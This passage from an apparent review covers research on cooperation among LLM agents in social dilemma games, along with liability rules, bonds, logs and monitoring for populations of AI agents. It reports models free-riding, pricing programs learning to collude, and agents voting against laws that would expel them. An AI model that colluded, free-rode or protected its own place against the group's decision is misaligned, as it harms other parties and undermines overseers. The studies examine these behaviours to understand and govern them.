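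The researchers then changed the prompt, which had called the loss a disaster and told the group that it must reach the target. More neutral wording made little difference. At zero risk, telling the player that nothing mattered to it except its own final cash payoff cut average contributions from 18.0 to 0.3 for Claude Haiku, from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini and from 18.1 to 4.8 for Qwen, but only from 39.8 to 36.7 for Grok.

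Even with this goal, only Luna clearly adjusted to the risk, giving 7.7 when the risk was 10 per cent and 20.1 when it was 90 per cent. Claude Haiku and Gemini gave about 20 at both levels. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether giving the fair share and reaching the target paid more than giving nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but in the game they gave nearly the same amount whatever the risk was.

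### The last round

Qwen's groups failed because almost every agent gave 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Theory predicts that agents will stop contributing in a known last round if stopping has no further consequences, but here another 2 from each agent would have reached the target. Qwen stopped just as often when its contribution was needed as when it wasn't, so it seems to have responded to the round number rather than to how much was in the pool.

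Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found the opposite pattern in an older generation of Qwen models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models played ten rounds of a public goods game with the same payoffs as Fehr and Gächter's, in which a self-interested player would give nothing. People typically start by giving about half their tokens and then give less and less, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size.

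Teo's models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as the theory of repeated games suggests. But they kept contributing in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Teo infers that they recalled a typical response to that type of game instead of working out what this one required. Teo's paper is a working draft that covers a single family of models, and it cites a benchmark of 25 models that did stop cooperating in the last round.

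### When different models meet

Copies of one model can appear well coordinated because they share a habit. Huynh and colleagues therefore also placed each model with five scripted partners who always gave nothing, always gave 2, always gave 4 or imitated the group. The model played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of these the fair share was also the optimal contribution. When partners gave fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for four of the models, while the risk explained at most 5 per cent. For a perfect optimiser, the risk would have explained half the variation.

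Some contributions could not have helped, whatever the partners did. Once the target was safe or out of reach, Qwen gave another 8 to 12 units per game on average, and Grok another 11 to 16. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of this.

In mixed groups, one agent's habit could make the whole group miss the target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached it, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups did. Gemini's groups aimed for exactly 120, so they failed if even one contribution was missing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku or Grok usually gave more than necessary, so they could still reach the target if one contribution was missing. Generous partners also encouraged free-riding. Luna gave only 10.5 when it played with five Grok agents.

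If users copy whoever does best, a model's success depends on whom they compare it with. If five agents give 20 and one gives 18, the pool ends at 118. At a risk of 90 per cent, the agent that gave 18 keeps 2.20 on average and the others keep 2. It would have kept 20 by giving its full share, but it still did better than the rest of its group.

Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents imitate others who earn more. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, imitation favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups then reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30, agents in groups without Qwen could earn more than Qwen did, and imitation favoured Gemini at risks of 50 and 90 per cent. These results changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the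 models.

A larger population therefore helped the fair sharers, but larger groups can have the opposite effect. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared-resource game. Half of the strategies were meant to benefit the group and half the individual agent. The models turned the strategies into 9,216 short programs, which lets researchers simulate hundreds of agents and inspect each strategy before using it.

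The simulations had 512 users, who tended to copy the model and attitude of others with higher payoffs. In large groups, selfish strategies took over and left everyone with low payoffs. In the public goods game, this happens because contributors get back less as the group grows. The group doubles each contribution and shares it equally, so an agent that contributes 1 gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Agents also saw only how many others had cooperated, not which ones, so they could not single out free riders.

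### Repetition, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to make cooperation worthwhile, in theory, for selfish agents. Their six agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points. The agents played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game.

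The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers let the more successful models become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners each round, whose past games are visible | 0.32 | Not tested |
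| The same, with the records of their earlier partners too | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best, though the margins of error (0.14 for repetition and 0.08 for mediators) are wide enough that repetition and mediators could rank in either order. The agents designed the contracts and mediators and voted on which proposals to use. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good for an agent as any other action, whatever the other agents did. One good proposal was often enough for the group.

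Repetition supported cooperation much less well when partners changed. Cooperating can then benefit an agent only if strangers reward a good record, and the models did not do this. They defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Showing the models more of the past slightly reduced cooperation, as did making further rounds more likely, which in theory should have increased it.

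Weaker models also had trouble with arrangements that should have protected them. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with mediators, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best option but then picked an action at random to stay unpredictable. Contracts could divide the gains unequally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56.

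Selection increased cooperation under these rules because defecting was no longer advantageous. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, where no rule made cooperation worthwhile, selection promoted selfish strategies. In both cases selection spread the strategies that the rules rewarded, as the theory would predict even if no single model calculated its payoffs.

### Sanctions

Contracts specify penalties in advance, but agents can also reward or punish one another afterwards. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents chose in each of 15 rounds between a public goods game with sanctions and one without. Every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally. In the version with sanctions, each agent had another 20 tokens and could spend each one to give another agent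 1 token or make it lose 3.

If all seven choose the same version, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 15.43. Six punishment tokens from the rest of the group would cost it 18, so the group can easily deter free-riding if its members are willing to pay. The table compares some of the results with those of people in a similar experiment. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

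| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Almost none by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did, but it used almost no punishment. Rewards have an advantage in this game because they only move a token from one agent to another, while each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. But a group that never punishes has little protection against an agent that doesn't respond to rewards.

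The two o1 models, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, often free-rode. In its explanations, o1-mini cited the game-theoretic argument for contributing nothing. It is less clear that reasoning in general makes models selfish, because o3-mini at the medium setting never free-rode and gave about half of its tokens throughout. The researchers ran these experiments in early 2025 on models that are now old, and they could afford only one run each for o1-preview and the highest setting of o3-mini. In later experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, newer models defected in single games with or without reasoning.

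### Laws that the agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) lets agents make their own rules. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish per round to survive. After each harvest, they can propose laws, written as short computer programs, which take effect if a majority approves. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or expel a member. Eight models played five runs of each version, or 40 runs in all.

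In the version with abundant fish, the lake can supply 50 units a round, and the agents need only 35. The group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 21 of 40 runs without laws (52.5 per cent) and 30 of 40 runs with them (75 per cent). The increase is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.035), but not after correction for Rehm's six comparisons (*p* = 0.21).

When the supply fell to 28 units, laws hardly helped. No group avoided starvation without them, and only 2.5 per cent did with them. The lake could then feed four agents but not five, so the group had to draw on savings or lose a member. (Rehm counts a run as a success if nobody starves, even if the group has expelled someone.)

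The agents proposed expulsions but rarely passed them. Laws whose preview named the member to be expelled made up 16.9 per cent of all proposals in the main experiment, and only 1.6 per cent of those laws passed. In a separate test, Rehm had the models vote on two versions of the same law. Only 8 per cent of votes were in favour when the preview named a member who would have to go immediately, compared with 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis.

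Self-interest explains part of this reluctance. In seven of the eight models, agents were less willing to support their own proposal if it turned out to expel them. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own laws 85 per cent of the time when they named someone else and 3 per cent when they named Qwen. But the models also refused to expel others, whereas the students in Kim and Lim's experiment usually put almost the whole loss on one member when a majority could decide. The members the students singled out lost only tokens in a single period, so the comparison doesn't show that models are kinder than people.

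Rehm tried three remedies for the severe shortage. Letting the models reason at greater length raised success to 27.5 per cent, but every successful group ended with fewer than five members. A common reserve of 100 units also raised success to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The shortage is at most 7 units a round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so the reserve could have fed everyone if the agents had fished sustainably and shared the reserve, but most groups did not. Allowing one agent to pass laws without a vote raised success to 15 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

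### Following payoffs and sharing by habit

The experiments produced different results on how selfish models are, partly because researchers gave the models different goals. Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points, and nearly all of them defected in single games. The original prompt in the catastrophe game set no such goal, and most models gave their fair share even when contributing was pointless. Adding a selfish goal removed most of these contributions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also left the goal open, and their models ranged from steady contributors to free riders.

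Models also differed greatly when given the same prompt. In Malenfant's scripted test, with a query cost of 0.10, raising an agent's share of the team reward from 0.40 to 0.50 would move Sol from never querying to always querying. Fable would query almost every time at either share. Changing the sharing rule would therefore change Sol's behavior, but with Fable it would mostly change who receives the reward.

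The sharing habit may come partly from training. Teo compared the same models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, and found that the tuned models contributed more at the start. Huynh and colleagues suggest that such training encourages models to contribute their share unless told otherwise, but their experiments do not test this. Models may also split equally because it is an obvious answer. When the researchers deleted the hints at an equal split from the prompt, Gemini still gave 2 in every round, an amount it could work out from the target.

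Agents that share out of habit can reach the cooperative outcome without incentives, but they do not adjust when circumstances change. In the catastrophe game, Gemini's groups did as well as possible at high risk but wasted half their money at low risk. Agents that follow payoffs can adapt to the risk, but they stop cooperating when the rule makes cooperation unprofitable.

### Do these games predict behaviour in deployment?

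A deployed agent rarely receives a table of payoffs. Its principal might tell it to finish a task quickly without mentioning that this slows down a server others use. The agent would have to notice the shared loss, estimate its principal's share, and then decide whether that share matters. The games provide the loss and the share, so they mainly test the decision.

Even within these experiments, agents' behaviour in one setting did not reliably predict their behaviour in another. Fable almost always paid for its partner's safety when the partner was scripted, but seldom did so at similar costs in the full game. Several models correctly identified the more profitable strategy but did not use it when they played. Rehm found that adding one sentence to the prompt could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Exact percentages from such games are therefore unlikely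 to hold in deployment.

The direction of an effect may be more reliable. In Malenfant's full game, all five models queried less when *k* rose from zero to 0.40, although they started from very different levels. But Muse also gave far more invalid answers at higher costs, so some of its apparent response to the incentive was a failure to follow the format.

Willis and colleagues mention a case outside the laboratory in which programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went offline. The companies running the programs got the data, and the losses fell on the websites, as they fall on outsiders in the building when nobody in the group pays. This fits the theory, but it may be better evidence about the companies' incentives than about how the programs made decisions.

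Users can also make the theory's predictions more accurate over time by replacing agents that cost them money. A model that shares losses by habit would then lose users wherever sharing is unprofitable, even if it never responds to incentives. So far, the evidence comes from simulations that assume users copy whoever earns more. Real users may not know what other people's agents earn, and they may choose a model for its price or coding ability instead.

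## What rules suit populations of AI agents?

An AI agent has no money of its own, and nobody can sue it. An AI system is not a legal person, so courts must trace responsibility to a person or company, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in their study of how American jurors assign fault for harm involving AI. A penalty for a careless agent must therefore fall on its principal or developer, come out of a bond that someone deposited in advance, or reduce the reward that trains the agent.

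### Where a penalty can fall

Suppose 100 firms use the same agent. It causes an expected loss of 9 a year at each firm, which the firm could prevent by spending 4 on supervision. The developer could prevent all the losses by spending 200 to retrain the agent, half the total cost of supervision.

If the principals are liable, each would pay up to 4 for a safer agent, because they could then stop supervising it. The developer could earn up to 400 by spending 200 on retraining, but only if the principals can tell that the agent is safer. If the developer is liable, it retrains the agent whether or not the principals would notice, because retraining costs 200 and the expected damages are 900.

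But principals also decide what their agents do. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use or whether it may pass work to other agents. If the developer paid for all the resulting harm, the user would have no reason to set limits. When the developer and the user can both prevent harm, a negligence standard can give each a reason to do so, as it does for drivers and pedestrians.

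Kolt applies the economics of principals and agents, and the law on people who act for others, to AI. He doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well for agents that act very fast, on a large scale and for reasons that are hard to interpret. He argues that liability needs new technical and legal infrastructure.

A bond makes money available even if nobody can find the principal later. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal, would require a deposit before an agent may accept high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

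The size of the bond needed to deter carelessness depends on how reliable the overseer is. If carelessness saves an agent 4 and the overseer catches half of all lapses, the bond must exceed 8. If the overseer also wrongly penalises 5 per cent of careful agents, the bond must exceed 4/(0.50 − 0.05), or about 8.89, and a bond of that size makes each careful agent lose about 0.44 on average. An injured party that receives the bond also has a reason to allege negligence.

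Tomašev and colleagues also recommend insurance with premiums that reflect risk. In the example, if an insurer charged 9 more for an unsupervised agent, firms would spend 4 on supervision, provided the insurer could check that they did.

A training penalty changes the agent's behaviour directly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without any agreement. When the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward of any program that charged more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, and large penalties almost eliminated it.

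Such a penalty compensates nobody. It also doesn't affect an agent that has stopped learning, unless the developer retrains it, and the developer needs a reason to do that. Training can therefore supplement a charge on principals or developers, but it can't replace one.

### Several names for one owner

Most of the rules in earlier sections assume that each agent is a separate party, but a firm can easily copy a program and register the copies under different names. In the early 2000s, Makoto Yokoo and co-authors showed that using multiple names in this way undermines truthful auctions.

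Suppose a computing service auctions two slots and charges VCG payments, so each winner pays the value the other bidders lose because it takes part. Firm 1 values the slots at 6 and 5, or 11 together. Firm 2 needs both slots and values the pair at 8. Firm 1 wins both slots in every row of the table.

| Firm 1's bids | Firm 1 pays |
|---|---|
| One name bids 11 for both slots | 8 |
| Two names bid 6 and 5 for one slot each | 3 + 2 = 5 |
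| Two names bid 8 each for one slot | 0 |

In the second row, the name that bids 6 pays 3, the difference between the value of 8 that firm 2 would get by winning without it and the 5 that the only other winner gets with it. In the last row, either name could match firm 2's bid alone, so neither seems to reduce the value the others get. Bidding honestly is still best for a bidder with one name, but the proof doesn't cover a bidder with two. Yokoo and his co-authors proved that no auction for combinations of goods can always be efficient and also give bidders no reason to use false names.

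False names can also undermine Moulin's mechanism, which offers agents equal shares of a fixed cost, drops those who refuse, and repeats until everyone remaining accepts. Suppose a service costs 12, and two firms value it at 9 and 5. The second refuses to pay 6, and the first then refuses to pay 12. If the first registers twice, each name's share is 4. The second firm accepts and the first pays 8 in total, so both gain. The false name produces the efficient outcome here, but the designer can no longer count on honest reports.

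As with claims on an insolvent agent's assets, rules based on the number of agents can reward owners for splitting or merging them. Suppose three firms split a bill of 12 according to how many agents each has registered. A firm with four agents pays 8 when the other two have one each, but would pay only 4 if it ran all its work through one registered agent. Charging in proportion to computing time or recorded harm avoids this.

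Copies also weaken the threat of exclusion. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could respond to a sanction on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1" with slightly different parameters and a clean record. In a repeated game, losing its partners' trust doesn't deter an agent that can return under a new name after every lapse. New names therefore have to be expensive. For example, each could require a bond worth more than the agent could gain from a lapse.

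Tomašev and colleagues would instead tie the cryptographic identifier of every agent, including agents that other agents create, to its owner's verified legal identity. A rule could then treat all of a firm's agents as one party. The firm could still set up shell companies, but that takes more time and money than copying a program.

### Several owners on one model

The opposite problem arises when agents of competing firms all rely on the same model for their decisions. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats the providers of such models as the players. In their theory, each provider maximises the combined payoff of its clients, and the clients follow its instructions.

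One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between randomly matched agents. Two cooperators lose 2 each and two defectors lose 4 each. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 5. An independent agent should always defect. But suppose one provider guides 90 per cent of the agents in each role and another guides the rest. The large provider's clients mostly meet one another, so it tells them to cooperate, and they lose 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.30 on average. The small provider tells its clients to defect, and they lose 0.1 × 4 = 0.40 on average.

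When the three agents in the building split losses equally, an independent agent that spends 4 on care saves itself only 3. A provider that guides two of the three bears two thirds of every loss. Each lapse therefore costs it 6, more than the 4 spent on care, so it has both agents take care. In larger groups, an equal split gives a provider enough reason to do this if it guides more than 4/9 of all the agents. Earlier, two agents who agreed to take care together each had a reason to break the agreement, but a shared model removes that reason.

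This kind of cooperation may not last if users can switch providers. Clients of the large provider lose almost six times as much as those of the small one, so they have a reason to leave. If the large provider's share fell below half, telling all its clients to cooperate would no longer be its best response to a rival that always defects. Shaki and colleagues hold the shares fixed and leave switching for later work. They also show that size can be an advantage in other games, such as one that rewards agents for matching the majority. If each provider guides agents in only one role, such as buyers but never sellers, the outcomes are the same as without providers.

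Repetition can sustain cooperation between providers too, but a provider sees only what agents did, not whose advice they followed. Shaki and colleagues solve this by having the providers take turns under review. Suppose all agents are meant to take care, and the provider under review guides 20 per cent of them. In a few rounds, which it picks secretly and at random, it makes all its agents careless.

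- If more than 20 per cent of agents are careless in some round, the provider under review can't be the only cause. Its review ends, and the next provider's begins.
- If the figure never exceeds 20 per cent but carelessness is more frequent than the tests should make it, the others punish the provider under review.

A provider that cheats during another provider's review will eventually cheat during a test, which ends that review and later leads to a review of the cheater. This approximately extends the folk theorem to providers that are patient enough and know one another's shares. The paper does not claim that current providers behave this way.

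Shared models also make losses harder to insure. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 90. If they fail independently, the total loss averages 900 with a standard deviation of 270. If they share a flaw and all fail together, the average is the same, but they have a one-in-ten chance of losing 9,000. A pool of 2,000 would almost always cover the losses in the first case but would fail one time in ten in the second.

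Leniency for the first to report may also be less effective among AI agents that act on one provider's instructions, because they don't fear, as cartel members do, that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues propose such leniency for colluding AI agents, with larger benefits for earlier reports. They also propose rewarding a separate monitoring agent for its reports, which seems more promising.

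### When nobody can trace the cause

Making agents bear the losses they cause requires a record of what each agent did. Tomašev and colleagues recommend logs to which agents can only add entries, with each entry cryptographically linked to the one before so that later changes can be detected. Investigators could then trace a harmful outcome back through a series of agents to the decision that started it.

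Idowu and colleagues regard attribution as the main obstacle to sanctions, because it is extremely hard to tell which parts of a network or its training produced collusion. To apply a liability rule, we need to know whose agent triggered the loss, but not why the model acted as it did. However, a log shows only the order of events, so charging agents for the difference they made also requires working out what would have happened without them.

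Sometimes the designer can charge an agent for harm as soon as the agent causes it. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a database that many agents search. An agent that adds redundant text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a fee that rises with how similar its text is to what the database already holds. This is a form of marginal-cost pricing, and it requires no investigation afterwards. Similarity can be a wrong estimate of harm, since duplicates are sometimes useful.

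The hardest cases are those where no single decision looks wrong. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. American negligence law generally requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's careless act and that the defendant could have foreseen it. Suppose 50 trading agents each sell a little when a price falls, and together they cause a crash. The crash would still have happened if any one of them had not sold, and none of their owners could easily have foreseen it. A court might therefore find none of the owners liable, and the victims would bear the loss.

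Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating such a group as a single legal entity, as a company is when it pays for harm that its employees cause together. Victims would then not have to identify the agent responsible. But a company has assets and managers who can discipline staff, and a loose group of agents may have neither. Someone would have to provide the group with capital, and its members would still need a rule for dividing the losses. That rule would face the same difficulties as in any team where nobody observes individual effort.

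If those responsible can't be made to pay, an operator can restrict the agents themselves. Idowu and colleagues list sanctions such as cutting off communication channels, removing access to tools, and excluding agents temporarily or permanently. An operator can apply these even when an agent's owner is insolvent, but if they are too harsh, agents may also avoid useful cooperation.

Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping some of the thresholds that trigger an intervention secret, because agents could otherwise stay just below them. The designer should still announce the penalty for a lapse, because agents won't be deterred by a penalty they don't know.

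### The law in late 2026

The main change in Europe is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the product liability rules of 1985. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, even when a company supplies it as a cloud service, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Claimants must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless.

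If several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the victim hold them jointly and severally liable. These companies may include component makers, providers of related services, importers, and any business that substantially modifies a product, according to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* A manufacturer may agree in advance not to recover money from a small software supplier if its software proves defective. The manufacturer then has a strong reason to check the software before using it.

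The directive also makes it risky to keep poor records. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if they don't. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) therefore advises companies to preserve evidence about safety and decision-making. The presumptions, which defendants may rebut, could also help victims who can't reconstruct a chain of failures themselves.

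Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so it doesn't help a firm that loses money because of another firm's agents. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Contracts and national law therefore still govern most losses between businesses.

National governments have been slow to implement the new rules. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had passed the necessary law, while ten other countries had published drafts. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Matheson reported that Ireland had not published a draft. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 extending strict product liability to software and AI, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

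The US state of Colorado has chosen a different rule for some discrimination claims. Nguyen and colleagues report that its 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as a voice-cloning scam and an AI system that deleted a company's data. Each participant judged two cases, assigning a percentage of the fault to the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI system. They divided the fault again after learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and a third time after also learning how their percentages would translate into money.

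In the first round, 36 per cent of participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI system in at least one case, for a total of 97 judgments. In 71 of these, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in the second round instead of going entirely to the deployer. Part of this shift could come from participants scaling up the remaining shares to reach 100 per cent. After allowing for that, blame still moved to the victim or the user in 26 of the 95 judgments where the calculation was possible.

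One participant first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. In the second round, the participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer, 45 to the user and nothing to the AI system. The table shows how this would affect a victim who lost $100,000 if the user had no money.

| Fault of victim, deployer and user | Victim receives if the deployer owes only its share | Victim receives under joint and several liability |
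|---|---|---|
| 10, 55 and 35 (the deployer takes the AI's share) | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 25, 30 and 45 (the participant's answer) | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the victim against the user's insolvency but not against being assigned extra blame. A court could avoid both problems by treating the AI system like an employee, whose share of fault goes to the employer. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and because the total of 64 per cent passed the state's 60 per cent threshold, the employer became liable for the whole loss.

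A possible objection to joint and several liability is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The study found little sign of this. Explaining the rule raised the proportion of judgments that gave the deployer at least 1 per cent of the fault by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −6.4 to 7.5). For a version that applies only if the deployer is at least 51 per cent at fault, the estimate was 6.8 points (interval −1.3 to 14.9). One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10 to exactly 51 per cent and justified the change with a new assumption about the case.

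Nguyen and colleagues combined these two rules with two that reduce or remove compensation when victims are at fault, and found a small shift of 3.9 points in the victims' favour. They conclude that joint and several liability should apply to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. But their participants read short descriptions alone and did not learn who could afford to pay, so a real jury that sees an injured victim and a penniless user might behave differently. The experiment also didn't test whether the rule would make deployers more careful.

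### A rule for a shared computing service

Four firms run equal numbers of agents on a shared computing service. An outage causes a loss of 120, which the firms have agreed to cover. If all of them limit their agents' requests, an outage happens in 5 per cent of weeks. Limits cost a firm 5 a week. Each firm that doesn't use them raises the weekly probability of an outage by 10 percentage points, which adds 12 to the expected weekly loss.

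The total cost is 4 × 5 + 0.05 × 120 = 26 a week if every firm sets limits, and 0.45 × 120 = 54 if none does. A firm sets limits only if going without them would cost it more than 5.

| Rule | Payment by the firm that caused an outage | Payment by each other firm | Weekly cost to a firm of having no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| The causer pays | 120 | 0 | 12 |
| Every firm pays a fixed charge | 50 | 50 | 5 |
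| The causer pays but has only 30 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| The causer pays and has deposited 50 | 50 | 23.3 | 5 |

**If the service logs causes,** the firm that causes an outage should pay for it, and the firms should split the cost of any other outage in proportion to their use. The logs needn't be perfect. Even if they identified the wrong firm 20 per cent of the time, going without limits would still cost a firm 9.60 a week. If one firm's failure sets off others, that firm should pay only for the losses that the rest of the chain would have avoided had it not failed.

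A firm must not be able to gain by deleting its logs. If it could pass off an outage it caused as unexplained, it would pay 30 instead of 120, and limits would no longer be worthwhile. The agreement should therefore presume that a firm with missing records caused the outage. This rule requires the firms to give up some confidentiality and pay for logging, but it is worth up to 28 a week more than an equal split.

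**If the firms can see only that an outage has happened,** each should pay slightly more than 50, whoever caused it. Limits are then the best choice for every firm, whatever the others do. But the payments for an outage total at least 200, so an outsider must take the extra 80. The outsider can return this money by paying each firm about 1 every week, which balances the account on average when all the firms are careful. The operator of the service shouldn't hold the money, because it could profit by causing outages.

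This rule gives up exact balance, and it makes careful firms pay 50 instead of 30 when they have bad luck. Its effect also depends on how many players decide independently. If one model provider decided for all four firms, each lapse would cost it 20 a week but raise the expected loss by only 12, so it would take precautions that cost more than they save. An equal split would give this provider the right incentive without any outsider.

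If a firm may be insolvent, it should deposit slightly more than 50 before its agents can use the service. That is enough to make the firm set limits when the service logs causes, but it covers less than half of the 120 lost in an outage. The other firms must agree to cover the rest, or the firm must deposit the full 120. Either way, the deposit ties up money and excludes firms that can't raise it, even if they would have used the service safely.

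Without a deposit, the poor firm's carelessness would cost each of the other three firms 3 a week. They would lose less by paying for its limits, at 1.67 each. The operator could also impose the limits itself. This requires no money from the poor firm, but the operator would have to know which requests are worth the risk.

Insolvency is harder to deal with when nobody knows the causes. A careful firm would then lose 50 through bad luck about once every 20 weeks and have to replace its deposit each time. In that case, better logs may be worth more than larger deposits because they would reduce what a careful firm pays for other firms' lapses.

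None of these agreements binds outsiders. If a defect in the service destroyed a consumer's private files, the consumer could claim the whole loss from any company liable under the European directive. The firms' agreement would affect only how they split the compensation among themselves.
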